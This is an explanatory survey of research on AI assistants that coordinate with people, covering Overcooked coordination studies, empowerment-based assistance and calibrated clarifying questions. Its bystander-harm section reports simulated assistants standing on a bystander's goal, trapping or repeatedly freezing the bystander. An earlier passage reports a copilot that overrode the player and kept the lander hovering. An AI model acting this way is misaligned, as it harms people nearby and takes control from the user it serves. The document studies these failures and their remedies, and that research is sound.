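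An assistant can learn to adapt by training with a different simulated partner in each game, without being told what that partner is like. If it can remember the game so far, it scores best by noticing how its partner behaves and adjusting, so a designer doesn't have to specify how people act. A real person doesn't have to resemble any one of the simulated partners, as long as the habits that work with all of them also work with the person. The aim is *zero-shot coordination*, which means working well with a new partner without practicing together first. Most of the evidence comes from a single cooking game.

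### Perfect opponents and perfect partners

In *self-play*, a program practises with copies of itself. Programs trained this way have beaten human experts at Go and other competitive games without playing against people in training. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains why this success may not carry over to cooperation. When one player's gain is the other's loss, a program that plans for a perfect opponent will get at least the score it planned for. In the paper's example, it picks a move that earns 3 against the best reply, and gets 7 because the opponent makes a mistake. When both players share the reward, the score planned for a perfect partner is the most the program can get. It picks the move that leads to 8 if the partner replies perfectly, but the partner makes a mistake and both get 1, the worst result in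 the game.

Copies of a program that train together can also develop private codes. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, programs trained this way learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, a convention no person would immediately understand.

Carroll and colleagues tested the idea in a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Each soup earns both of them 20 points. At each step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or use whatever is in front of them. Carroll and colleagues designed five kitchens, which later studies reused:

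| Kitchen | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|
| Cramped Room | The cooks easily bump into each other |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each cook is better placed for a different job |
| Coordination Ring | Cooks who go round the ring in opposite directions block each other |
| Forced Coordination | Neither cook can make and serve a soup alone |
| Counter Circuit | Passing onions over the counter is quicker than carrying them round it |

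They recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen and used half of the data to train an imitation model by behaviour cloning. This crude model sometimes got stuck walking into its partner, so they added a rule that made it act at random after three steps in the same place. They then trained one agent with this model as its partner, and others by self-play or within a population of agents that learned together. A second imitation model, made from the other half of the data, stood in for a person during testing. The self-play and population agents did very well with partners like themselves and far worse with the stand-in.

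Sixty people then played in all five kitchens, each person with one type of agent. The agent trained with the imitation model scored highest in three kitchens and about as well as the best other agent in the remaining two. As in Minecraft, the imitation model predicted people's actions much better than the reward-trained agents did.

The failures were often simple. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent used only the top pot and waited for the person to collect its soup while the person was filling the bottom pot. In Coordination Ring, it would move in only one direction and kept colliding with people until they gave way. The gap was smaller with people than in simulation, probably because people learned the agent's habits and worked around them.

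### Simulated partners instead of recordings

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) argued that an agent needs varied partners, which a computer can supply. The lesson in 2019 had been that it needs data about people. In their method, *fictitious co-play*, they first trained 32 agents by self-play, each from a different random starting point so that the agents could settle on different conventions. They saved a copy of each agent before training, when it reached half its final score, and at the end, which gave them 96 partners ranging from beginners to experts. They then trained a new agent to do well with all of these partners. The partners were frozen, so the new agent had to do all the adapting.

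The agent performed much better when its training included less skilled partners. When Strouse and colleagues trained an agent only with the finished experts, it delivered 4.7 soups per game with a stand-in for a person, compared with 10.6 for the full method. With an untrained partner, it delivered 1.0, compared with 8.6 for the full method.

In a study with 114 people, teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered the most soup. People also preferred this agent to all the others, including one trained with an imitation model. In four of the five kitchens it spent more time moving than the other agents did, which suggests that it got stuck behind people less often. Where there were two pots, it used them about equally, as people do, while the other agents strongly favoured one. However, Strouse and colleagues recorded only five human games per kitchen and used half of that data to train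 the imitation model. Their result shows that training with varied simulated partners can work better than training with a model built from a small amount of human data, but more human data might have produced a better agent.

*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), by Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, found that Overcooked players differ in the way this method assumes, following several distinct conventions. Their agent, CoMeDi, trained with partners chosen for their different conventions. It was the only agent in the study with which people scored higher than the 3.25 they averaged with an expert human partner.

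### One partner, many kitchens

Carroll and colleagues had considered whether their result arose simply because an imitation model behaves erratically and so puts the agent in a wider range of situations. They thought this unlikely, but guessed that self-play might work better if a single agent had to cope with any kitchen, because the agent would then need more general ways of coordinating.

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, began with a small game in which two players have to reach different green squares. A self-play agent learns a rule such as "I go up and you go down", which fails with a partner who learned the opposite. A fictitious co-play agent can learn to go to whichever square its partner doesn't, but only when the squares are in places it has seen before. Jha and colleagues trained an agent with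 copies of itself while changing the squares and starting positions every game. It came within about 2.5% of a perfect player's score when it played with a new partner on an arrangement it hadn't seen.

Jha and colleagues then wrote a program that can generate about 10^17 different workable Overcooked kitchens, and trained an agent across them by self-play. A private convention that depends on a pot being in one corner fails when the pot's position changes, so the agent is more likely to learn general habits that people also have, such as keeping out of the other cook's way. Agents trained in a single kitchen, including those trained by fictitious co-play, scored zero in all 100 new kitchens. The researchers suggest that such agents learn sequences like "move to the third cell from the left" instead of learning to cook onions and deliver them.

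Eighty people played in one of two kitchens, Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring, neither of which the new agent had seen. They scored significantly more with it than with fictitious co-play, but less than with E3T. E3T had been trained in those kitchens by self-play, with some randomness added to its partner's moves. Yet people rated the new agent as more adaptable and less frustrating than E3T, and it collided with them least. Jha and colleagues think its adaptability may have lowered its score, because it adapted to people even when they played badly.

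### Varying both at once

All of these methods train an agent π to maximise an average score:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{p,\,m}\big[S(\pi, p, m)\big]$$

Here *S* is the score when the agent works with partner *p* in kitchen *m*. The methods differ in what they average over.

| Method | Partner in training | Kitchens in training |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | A copy of the agent | One |
| Fictitious co-play | Many saved agents | One |
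| Cross-environment cooperation | A copy of the agent | Many |
| Cross-Environment Co-Play | Many saved agents | Many |

Jha and colleagues had tried varying both partners and environments and got poor results with standard networks. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, made the combination work. In their method, *Cross-Environment Co-Play*, they trained agents by self-play across many kitchens and saved each one at an early, a middle and a late stage. They froze six of these agents, with their saved versions, as partners for a new agent, which also trained across many kitchens. The new agent also had to predict the game's next state, and it did clearly worse without this task.

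Training in varied places isn't enough to prepare an agent for new partners, as a test outside the kitchen shows. Two players had to meet at one of two goals and stay there. With new partners and goals in new places, the agent trained by cross-environment cooperation scored about half as much as the co-play agent. It had still formed conventions that a stranger didn't share, even though the goals moved around in training.

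In the human study, 73 people each played one 200-step game with each of six agents, in random order, in either Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. Teams with the co-play agent scored significantly higher on average than teams with any of the other five. People also rated it as more adaptable, less frustrating and less often in their way than the others. Four of the other agents, including fictitious co-play and CoMeDi, had trained in the kitchen used for the test, while the co-play agent had never seen it. This is good evidence that experience can transfer to new people and new places at the same time. However, the comparison left out E3T, which had outscored cross-environment cooperation in the study by Jha and colleagues.

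Training with more varied partners doesn't always produce a better agent. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the agents in each pool disagreed about what to do in the same situation. Disagreement was 0.30 in their own pool, 0.31 in fictitious co-play's and 0.43 in CoMeDi's, but CoMeDi did worse with people.

### Partners who have to take another route

*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, May 2026) creates variety in a more targeted way. It penalises simulated partners for entering or coming near certain states, such as standing in a particular spot. The partners must still deliver soup, so they find another way to do it. The agent trains partly with these partners and partly with copies of itself, and is never told which states are blocked. Blocking something essential, such as picking up a plate, would only produce a useless partner, so the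 method gradually stops blocking the states that reduce the score most when blocked.

The table shows average scores when an agent plays with a copy of itself and when it plays with an agent that learned separately by the same method.

| Method | Counter Circuit, copy | Counter Circuit, stranger | Coordination Ring, copy | Coordination Ring, stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 158 | 32 | 287 | 41 |
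| Fictitious co-play | 103 | 107 | 159 | 166 |
| Cross-environment cooperation | 82 | 52 | 203 | 175 |
| State blocking | 246 | 168 | 333 | 316 |

Forty people then played one-minute games in all five kitchens without knowing which agent they were playing with. State blocking gave the highest score in every kitchen, the fewest collisions per delivery and the best ratings for smooth teamwork. It also needed 30 million training steps, compared with 3 billion for cross-environment cooperation. But Kang and colleagues tuned the method to each environment and didn't test the agent in kitchens it hadn't been trained in. Neither they nor Zhang and colleagues tested the other team's agent, so it is unclear which works better with people.

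The rankings also differ between studies. Kang and colleagues found that fictitious co-play averaged 160 with unfamiliar partners across the four kitchens in their main comparison, while cross-environment cooperation averaged 132. Jha and colleagues had found that cross-environment cooperation did better than fictitious co-play.

### A cook who wants tomato soup

In standard Overcooked, both players know that the goal is to deliver as much soup as possible, and the agent's reward function already specifies it. The agent has to predict which pot a person will use or which way they will walk, but it doesn't have to infer what they want. Good results in this game are therefore evidence that experience can replace a hand-written model of behaviour, but they provide little evidence that it can replace goal inference. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that fictitious co-play requires a known,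 fixed reward function and that their agents aren't designed to infer human preferences in general.

Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, showed what happens when a person does want something else. In their Distant Tomato kitchen, the cooks can make soup from three onions or three tomatoes. The tomatoes are further away, so onion soup earns points faster, and every partner in the fictitious co-play pool learned to make only onion soup. When a person starts a tomato soup, the agent trained with that pool adds onions and makes the soup worthless. The agent scored 15.6 with a scripted partner that always put tomatoes in the pot.

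Yu and colleagues addressed this by giving the simulated partners their own preferences. They assigned random positive or negative weights to events such as picking up an ingredient or delivering a soup, trained a partner for each set of weights, and kept those that behaved differently from one another. These made up half of the final pool of 36 partners, and the other half simply tried to score points. An agent trained with the pool scored 277.9 when paired with the tomato script, which wasn't in the pool.

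Sixty volunteers, split between five kitchens, also played with the agents. In Distant Tomato, the new agent correctly added tomatoes to a partly filled pot 1.41 times per game on average, while the other agents never did. When people cooked onions, the new agent scored 340 and fictitious co-play scored 344, so the flexibility barely reduced its score. When people could play freely, before the experimenters asked them to aim for a high score, they clearly preferred the new agent.

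This extends the case for experience to people with unusual tastes, but only partly, because the agent still trains to earn the game's points while the simulated partner pursues its hidden preferences. The agent helps with tomato soup because that is how to score with a partner who keeps adding tomatoes. Another scripted partner keeps putting dishes on the counters. With that partner in Counter Circuit, the new agent scored 78.5 and fictitious co-play scored 57.0, but those points are for soup made in spite of the dishes. If the partner was laying the table, the score would not reflect whether the agent helped. An agent rewarded according to the partner's hidden preferences would be playing an assistance game, and its training would be much like that of the Minecraft assistant.

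### People adapt as well

Simulated partners usually have fixed habits, but a person may change plans after seeing what the agent does. Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues point out in *NestRL* (2026) that an agent trained with varied partners may not learn to adapt to them, because it may find one way of playing that works tolerably with everyone. They tested this in a version of Overcooked where two cooks must agree on one of three salads without talking. Agents trained by existing methods succeeded about 95% of the time with partners whose behavior never changed, but 35% to 56% of the time with partners who adapted to them.

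The paper's own method has two steps. The first trains partners with cooks who each stick to one recipe, so the partners learn to wait to see what the other cook does. The second trains the agent with these partners, so the agent learns to commit to a recipe first. In a study with 25 people, teams completed the salad in 79.6% of games with this agent and in 52.0% with PACE, an earlier adaptive agent.

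All three salads earn the same reward, so it doesn't matter who chooses. But if the person had a favourite, an agent that has learned to lead could choose the salad before the person had shown a preference. Biswas and colleagues leave hidden goals of this kind to future work.

People adapt better when they can tell what the agent is about to do. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, trained a separate program to predict an agent's next three moves and showed its predictions to players as arrows and icons. Among 87 participants, those who saw the predictions scored higher in four of five kitchens, with both self-play and fictitious co-play agents. Random predictions didn't help. The fifth kitchen had an obvious way to divide the work, so players had little need to guess what the agent would do. Some of what looks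 like poor adaptation by an agent may therefore occur because the person can't predict the agent.

### Does the 2026 agent have a model of people?

The next state of a kitchen depends on what the other cook does, so an agent that learns to predict that state has to learn something about its partner. Zhang and colleagues' co-play agent predicted the movements of both its training partners and the human participants well above chance. It also came to represent its partner's skill. A simple classifier could identify from the agent's internal activity whether a simulated partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training, and the classifier became more accurate as the game went on. With human partners, the same classifier's estimates loosely tracked how much Overcooked experience they reported.

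The agent also acts differently with partners of different skill. In one situation, the upper pot holds two onions, the nearer pot holds one, and the agent is carrying another. With a skilled partner, the agent tends to use the nearer pot, since it can rely on the partner to bring more onions. With a weak partner, it tends to finish filling the upper pot so that at least one soup gets cooked.

It is reasonable to call this a human model, because the agent holds information about its current partner, updates it during the game and acts differently because of it. Predicting the partner also helps in the state-blocking method, where removing that component cut the score with strangers in Counter Circuit from 168 to 142. The strongest argument for experience is therefore that an agent can learn a human model from simulated partners, without a designer having to write one or collect data from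 people.

But the agent models a partner's behaviour and skill, not their goals. Zhang and colleagues note that it captures broad skill level more than specific intentions. All its training partners had learned to deliver soup for the same reward. Someone who walked past the onions to fetch tomatoes would be unlike any of them, and the agent might well treat that person as a beginner.

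## Helping by widening what the person can do

Some researchers build assistants that increase a person's power to reach any goal, so the assistant needs no list of possible goals. An assistant that guesses from such a list can get in the way if the list is endless or lacks the right goal. For example, a cook who walks past the onions to fetch tomatoes may be making soup, salad or something no designer thought of, but moving a crate out of the way helps in every case.

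*AvE: Assistance via Empowerment* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that controls four doors, A to D. The person wants to go through C. A robot that tries to infer the person's goal mistakes it for B and opens only that door. A robot that tries to widen the person's options opens both B and C. It leaves A shut because the person can't fit through it, and D because it leads to the same place as C. The paper also considers how much the robot should do for the person. If heavy objects block a hallway, a robot could carry the person past them, but clearing a path leaves the person in charge.

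### Measuring influence in bits

*Empowerment* measures how much a person's actions can influence what happens later. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005. For a person in state *s*, it is

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S') = \max_{p(a)} \big[ H(S') - H(S' \mid A) \big]$$

Here *A* is the person's sequence of actions and *S'* is the state some steps later. *H*(*S'*) is the uncertainty about that state when the actions are unknown, and *H*(*S'* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains once they are known. The difference is the *mutual information* between actions and later states. Empowerment is the maximum of this difference over every way the person might choose their actions, so it depends on what they could do, not on what they will do (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013, *Empowerment*).

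Suppose a person can reliably reach any of four rooms. If they choose each room equally often, the uncertainty about which room they will enter is log₂ 4 = 2 bits beforehand and zero afterwards, so their empowerment is 2 bits. An assistant that opens a door to four more rooms raises it to log₂ 8 = 3 bits. When chance plays no role, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of reachable states, as *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) sets out.

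Empowerment falls when the person's actions have unpredictable results. If a lift serves two rooms and goes to the wrong one 10% of the time, the person has 0.53 bits of empowerment, compared with 1 bit if the lift were reliable. If the lift ignores the buttons and picks a room at random, the person has zero bits, however many rooms there are.

### Assistance via Empowerment

Du and colleagues add the person's empowerment to the assistant's reward:

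$$R = R_{\text{original}} + c\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}$$

The original reward covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions, and *c* sets how much empowerment counts.

Computing empowerment takes too long for an assistant that learns alongside a person, so Du and colleagues also use a faster substitute. The program simulates several random sequences of actions from the current state and measures the variance of the final states. This measure is crude because the variance can be lower for someone with more options. Someone who can reach only the two ends of a 10-metre corridor has 1 bit of empowerment and a variance of 25, while someone who can stop at any of its 11 one-metre marks has 3.5 bits but a variance of only 10. Gusts of wind would also raise the variance without giving the person more control.

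Du and colleagues compared their method with goal inference by simulating a person trapped by blocks on a grid. The assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see the person's goal. The table shows how often the person reached the goal and the average number of steps in successful runs.

| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the true one | 100%, 4.35 steps | 100%, 2.57 steps |
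| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92%, 4.51 steps | 55%, 3.30 steps |
| Infers the goal, with every square a candidate | 90%, 4.35 steps | 50%, 2.27 steps |
| Maximises empowerment | 100%, 5.24 steps | 100%, 4.80 steps |
| Maximises the cheaper substitute | 99%, 8.79 steps | 100%, 6.71 steps |

Goal inference is faster when the list of possible goals is short and includes the right one. It failed when the assistant moved a block onto the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, the assistant learned nothing new from this, and both stayed stuck. A better goal-inferring assistant might treat the waiting as evidence, so part of the gap is due to the particular method tested. Du and colleagues suggest a hybrid, since an assistant that switched to empowerment when stuck would move the block away.

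They also tested the substitute measure with 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a difficult video game in which the player fires thrusters to land between two flags. A software copilot received the lander's state and the player's last 20 inputs, but not the location of the flags. People landed successfully 33% of the time with a copilot trained with the empowerment bonus and 17% of the time with one trained without it. The bonus led the copilot to slow and steady the lander, which left the player free to steer. People also agreed more strongly that this copilot made parts of the task easier, but their sense of control was not significantly higher. Both copilots had been rewarded in training for landing between the flags, so they had learned the general task, though they did not have the flags' location in each game.

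When Du and colleagues gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and kept the lander hovering. A lander in the air can still reach many places, and landing gives up those options, so an assistant that only keeps options open may never let the person finish.

### Influence over the long run

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, replace what the person could do with what they actually do. Their *effective empowerment* is

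$$\mathcal{E} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, I(a_t; s^+ \mid s_t)\Big]$$

where $a_t$ is the person's action at time *t* and $s^+$ is the state a random number of steps later. The closer γ is to 1, the further ahead the measure looks.

To estimate this, neural networks learn to match each moment of play with the future that followed it, picking that future out from a batch of others. One network sees the person's action and another doesn't. Subtracting one score from the other gives, up to a constant,

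$$\log \frac{P(s^+ \mid s, a)}{P(s^+ \mid s)}$$

which says how much more likely the person's action made that future. This becomes the assistant's reward.

For example, suppose a person turns left or right equally often and ends up in the kitchen 80% of the time after turning left, but 20% of the time after turning right. The overall chance of ending up in the kitchen is 50%. A left turn that leads to the kitchen scores log₂(0.8/0.5) = 0.68, and one that leads elsewhere scores log₂(0.2/0.5) = −1.32. The average over both turns is 0.28 bits. If the assistant ensures that a left turn always leads to the kitchen and a right turn never does, the average rises to 1 bit.

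Myers and colleagues also proved a link between this measure and what the person wants. If *J* is the reward that a Boltzmann-rational person earns, averaged over all the reward functions they might have, then

$$J \ge \frac{e}{\beta}\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}$$

Quadrupling effective empowerment therefore doubles the lower bound on average reward, although the reward itself need not rise. The proof assumes that the person and assistant can reach every state, that γ is high enough, and that all ways of assigning rewards to states are equally likely. Under the last assumption, a person is as likely to care about the position of one crumb as about whether dinner is ready. The theorem averages over every conceivable person, so it implies little about people whose goals cluster around a few things.

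In the block-moving task with two blocks, the new method did about as well as Du and colleagues' method but learned more slowly. With more blocks it did much better, while the older method did worse than an assistant that moved at random. Myers and colleagues also tested it in Overcooked, with an imitation model playing the person:

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | Du and colleagues' method | Random assistant |
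|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The reward-inference assistant barely beat random movement in one kitchen and lost to it in another, Cramped Room, so outperforming that assistant is weak evidence against goal inference in general. The tests also used simulated people, not real ones. In Coordination Ring, the assistant trained to widen the person's options learned to wait until the person put an onion in a pot and then add one to the same pot, even when another pot was nearly full. This follows the person's lead, but filling the other pot might have produced soup sooner.

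### Coding assistants that stop at a decision

A programmer who accepts a long block of suggested code may then spend time fixing the one part based on a wrong assumption. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained language models to complete only the predictable part of the code and leave the next decision to the programmer.

The method takes finished programs, cuts each at a random point and uses a language model to estimate how likely the actual continuation was. The assistant learns to suggest the longest stretch whose total probability stays above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.93 and 0.5. The running product is 0.98, 0.93, 0.87 and 0.43, so the suggestion ends after the third piece.

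The reasoning is that a person has little influence when they type something anyone could have predicted. The uncertainty about someone's next action is an upper limit on the mutual information between that action and the future, so an unpredictable action can still have little influence. For example, a programmer's choice between the names "total" and "sum" is hard to predict and makes almost no difference, yet the assistant would stop and wait for it.

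When another language model played the programmer, the average success rate on difficult coding problems was 192% higher with this training than with ordinary fine-tuning. Ellis and colleagues then had 18 people try an assistant trained this way and an untrained one that could suggest up to 20 tokens (short pieces of text) at a time. Fourteen preferred the trained assistant. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the untrained assistant's, and later deleted fewer of the characters they had accepted from it. The trained assistant also made fewer and shorter suggestions. The study used competition problems, and none of the assistants tried to infer the programmer's goal or ask about it.

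This method is closer to goal inference than it looks. The probability of a continuation is an average over everything the programmer might be trying to do:

$$P(\text{text} \mid \text{program so far}) = \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid \text{program so far})\, P(\text{text} \mid \theta, \text{program so far})$$

Text is nearly certain only if almost all the likely goals lead to it. The assistant therefore takes the step those goals have in common, just as the gripper moves forward towards both cups. Nobody has to list the goals, but the language model still serves as a model of the person.

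### Options that nobody wants

People don't value all their options equally. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who have far fewer choices of holiday after having a child. An assistant that protected their options might discourage them from having the child they want.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that maximising empowerment can leave every goal out of reach. In the paper's example, a person has three steps and one of four goals. The robot can unlock either the way to the goals or a board of seven switches that affect none of them. With the board unlocked, the person can flip any one switch or do nothing at each step, which gives 8³ = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. With the goals unlocked, they can reach one of four goals at any of three steps, or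 none, which gives 13 histories, or 3.7 bits. A robot that maximises empowerment therefore unlocks the switches, and adding more switches can widen the gap between the two options without limit.

Effective empowerment avoids this problem. A person pursuing a goal would never touch the switches, so the board scores zero, while four equally likely goals within reach score 2 bits. But a person can still have influence without getting what they want. Suppose a drinks machine has one button for tea and one for coffee, and delivers the chosen drink 90% of the time and otherwise nothing. The user's choice has 0.9 bits of influence, and it has the same influence if someone swaps the wires so that the tea button gives coffee and the coffee button gives tea. Users who noticed would press the other button, so the swap matters most when they have no chance to learn.

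In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), Heitzig and Potham measure power by what people can achieve:

$$I = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\,2}$$

where $C_g$ is roughly the probability that the person would reach goal *g* if they tried. Four rooms that a person can certainly reach give 2 bits, but eight rooms that they reach only half the time give log₂(8 × 0.25) = 1 bit. The measure also penalises overwhelming people with choice. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 2 picks the wrong item more often as a menu grows, and their power is greatest with about six items. An empowerment maximiser would offer as many as possible.

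This repairs the definition, but the robot now needs a set of possible goals and a model of how people pursue each one, which empowerment was meant to make unnecessary. It still doesn't have to work out which goal the person has. Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the robot weights each goal by its estimated probability and updates the estimates as it watches the person, which would gradually turn it into an ordinary goal-inferring assistant. They have analysed only small theoretical examples.

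*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of people's conversations with AI assistants, defines empowerment as understanding one's situation and acting on one's own values, regardless of how many options one has. Under this definition, a prisoner can be empowered despite having few options, while a millionaire who has been deceived is not empowered because they misunderstand their situation.

### Harm to bystanders

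An assistant that moves an obstacle out of one person's way may put it in someone else's. In *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) raised this problem for caregiving, where family members and carers share the space with the person the assistant serves. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested it in Disempower-Grid, a set of small simulated worlds containing a user, a bystander and an assistant.

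Each world is a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander walk to their own goals, and a new goal appears whenever they reach one. The assistant learns to help only the user, either by maximising the user's empowerment over the next three steps or by pursuing the user's inferred goal. Yang and colleagues compared the bystander's effective empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random. The table gives the share of 100 random layouts in which the bystander lost any influence.

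| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Pursues the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Goal inference did not protect bystanders. The two kinds of assistant did similar harm when they had to move around the grid themselves, and the goal-directed one did significantly more when it could move any box. Serving a single person is enough to cause the harm, and wrong guesses about the user's goal may not be the reason for it. The paper's main text describes the goal-directed assistant as inferring the goal, but according to the appendix, the assistant could observe it.

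Some assistants stood on the bystander's goal, or arranged boxes to leave a narrow gap and stood in it. Others left the bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there. This counts as a loss only because a random assistant would sometimes have moved the box by accident. When the goal-directed assistant could freeze the bystander, it repeatedly stopped the bystander from moving near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The empowerment assistant had less reason to stop bystanders because its calculation assumes that they move at random.

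As a remedy, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. The new assistant increased the bystander's influence in 52% of 106 layouts where the original empowerment assistant had reduced it, and made no significant difference in the rest. The user earned significantly less reward and the bystander significantly more. The assistant must also know what actions every bystander can take, which is unlikely in a crowded room.

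A plain sum also lets a large gain for one person outweigh a loss for another. Heitzig and Potham instead combine people's power so that those with the least count most. In one version of their formula, two people with 2 bits each have a combined score of 1 bit, while a pair with 3 bits and 1 bit scores 0.68. No one has yet tested this rule in Disempower-Grid, and it would still give the user less help than an assistant that served only them.

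## Taking instructions and asking questions

People can spare an assistant a lot of guesswork by telling it what they want. The assistant of Fern and colleagues may make up to ten wrong offers before it finds one folder among 1,024, but the user could name the folder instead. People who favour instructions point out that in most everyday help, someone asks for something and the helper asks for clarification if the request is unclear.

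Speech has advantages over behaviour as evidence of a person's goal. A request identifies the goal before the person has moved, while movements often reveal it only near the end. Speech works just as well for someone with a tremor, and a person who changes their mind can say so in a few words. In the gem puzzles used to test CLIPS, words alone were better evidence of the goal than actions alone. Speech also keeps the person in charge, which mattered a great deal to people in the robot-arm studies.

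Large pretrained models have considerably weakened the traditional objection to instructing machines in words, which was that machines took words too literally or couldn't connect them to anything in the room. A model trained on a huge amount of writing will usually take "clear the table" to be about the dishes and not the tablecloth. If a robot can follow requests like that and ask when it is unsure, its designer doesn't need a list of goals, a formula for how people choose or a population of simulated partners. On this view, a robot rarely needs to infer goals from silent behaviour.

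### From a sentence to a movement

A *vision-language-action model* is a neural network that takes in camera images and a command and puts out movements. It usually starts as a model trained on images and text from the web, which is why a word like "mug" can pick out a mug the robot has never encountered. Developers then train it on recordings of robots at work, paired with commands, until it gives a high probability to the recorded movements:

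$$\pi(a \mid \text{images}, \text{command})$$

This is behaviour cloning, the method behind some of the simulated Minecraft players, with a command added to the input. The network produces the kind of movement that followed similar words in similar scenes. The formula has no θ, and the network doesn't assign probabilities to a person's possible goals and then plan for them.

Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) describes a model of this type, built to work in homes outside its training data. The company considers new homes the main difficulty because each has different objects in different places. The robot has to pick up an unfamiliar plate by the edge and put shoes somewhere sensible, not on the bed. Given the command "put the dishes in the sink", the model first generates a smaller step in words, such as "pick up the plate", and then the arm movements for that step.

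The robot company Figure divides the work between separate networks. In *Helix*, a slow system interprets the scene and the command, and a fast one turns the result into movements 200 times a second. The fast system can therefore adjust a grasp many times while the slow one is still working out what to do next. *Introducing Helix 02* extends the fast system to every joint, using cameras in the head and palms, touch sensors in the fingertips and the robot's sense of its own posture. A third network beneath it handles whole-body control, and Figure trained this network entirely in simulation.

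Commands can be quite loose. Figure's *Project Go-Big* reports that Helix learned to respond to "Go water the plants" by navigating a cluttered home. It learned this from first-person videos of people in their own homes, without any robot demonstrations. But the result only covers walking to the right place. To do the watering, a robot would also need to know which plants are dry and how much water a cactus should get, which the command doesn't specify.

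### When to ask

A vision-language-action model produces a movement whether or not the command was clear, so the robot needs a separate way to decide when to ask. The best-known method is KnowNo, from *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) by Ren, Dixit and colleagues. A language model lists a few things the request could mean, plus a "none of these" option, and gives each a probability. The robot discards the options whose probability is below a threshold. If only one is left, it acts. Otherwise, it asks for help.

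The clever part is how the threshold is set, since a language model's own probabilities may be badly overconfident. The designers collect some requests for which they know the right option and record the probability the model gave it. Suppose they have 19 of these and want the right option to survive the threshold at least 80% of the time. They sort the 19 probabilities from highest to lowest and take the one in position

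$$\lceil (19+1) \times 0.8 \rceil = 16$$

as the threshold. Say it is 0.25. A person now asks for "the cup", and the model gives 0.55 to the red cup, 0.30 to the blue cup, 0.10 to a glass and 0.05 to none of these. Both cups pass, so the robot asks which one. If the red cup had 0.85 and the blue one 0.10, only the red cup would pass and the robot would fetch it.

The guarantee comes from a counting argument. If the new request is of the same kind as the other 19, the probability of its right option is equally likely to fall in any of 20 places in the ranking, and 16 of those places are at or above the threshold. This holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, although the threshold will then be low and the robot will ask more often. Greater reliability also means more questions, because the threshold has to be lower. For 95%, it drops to the lowest of the 19 values. If that is 0.08,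 the robot has to ask in both of the cases above.

KnowNo's guarantee fails if people start making requests unlike those in the calibration set. It also covers only the choice of option, so the robot may choose correctly and still drop the cup. KnowNo also ignores whether the answer matters. If it gave two identical cups a probability of 0.5 each, it would ask which one the person wanted, even though either would do.

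Later methods reduce the number of questions. In *Introspective Planning* (2024), Liang, Zhang and Fisac had a language model write explanations of why earlier requests were or weren't ambiguous and look up the relevant ones for each new request. This improved the model's probabilities, so the robot could keep the same type of guarantee with fewer unnecessary questions. REVOIR, the conversational assistant of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, does take account of whether the answer matters, but to do so it needs an explicit estimate of what the user wants, which instructions were supposed to make unnecessary.

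### What people don't think to mention

KnowNo deals with ambiguous requests. Even a clear request can leave out something important because the person assumes it will happen anyway. Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, give the example of a tourist who asks for a route to an art museum. The tourist doesn't know the city has a metro and expects to cross the river and walk through the centre. They may be looking forward to both but see no reason to mention them. If the guide plans a metro journey, the tourist will reach the museum but may miss experiences they wanted.

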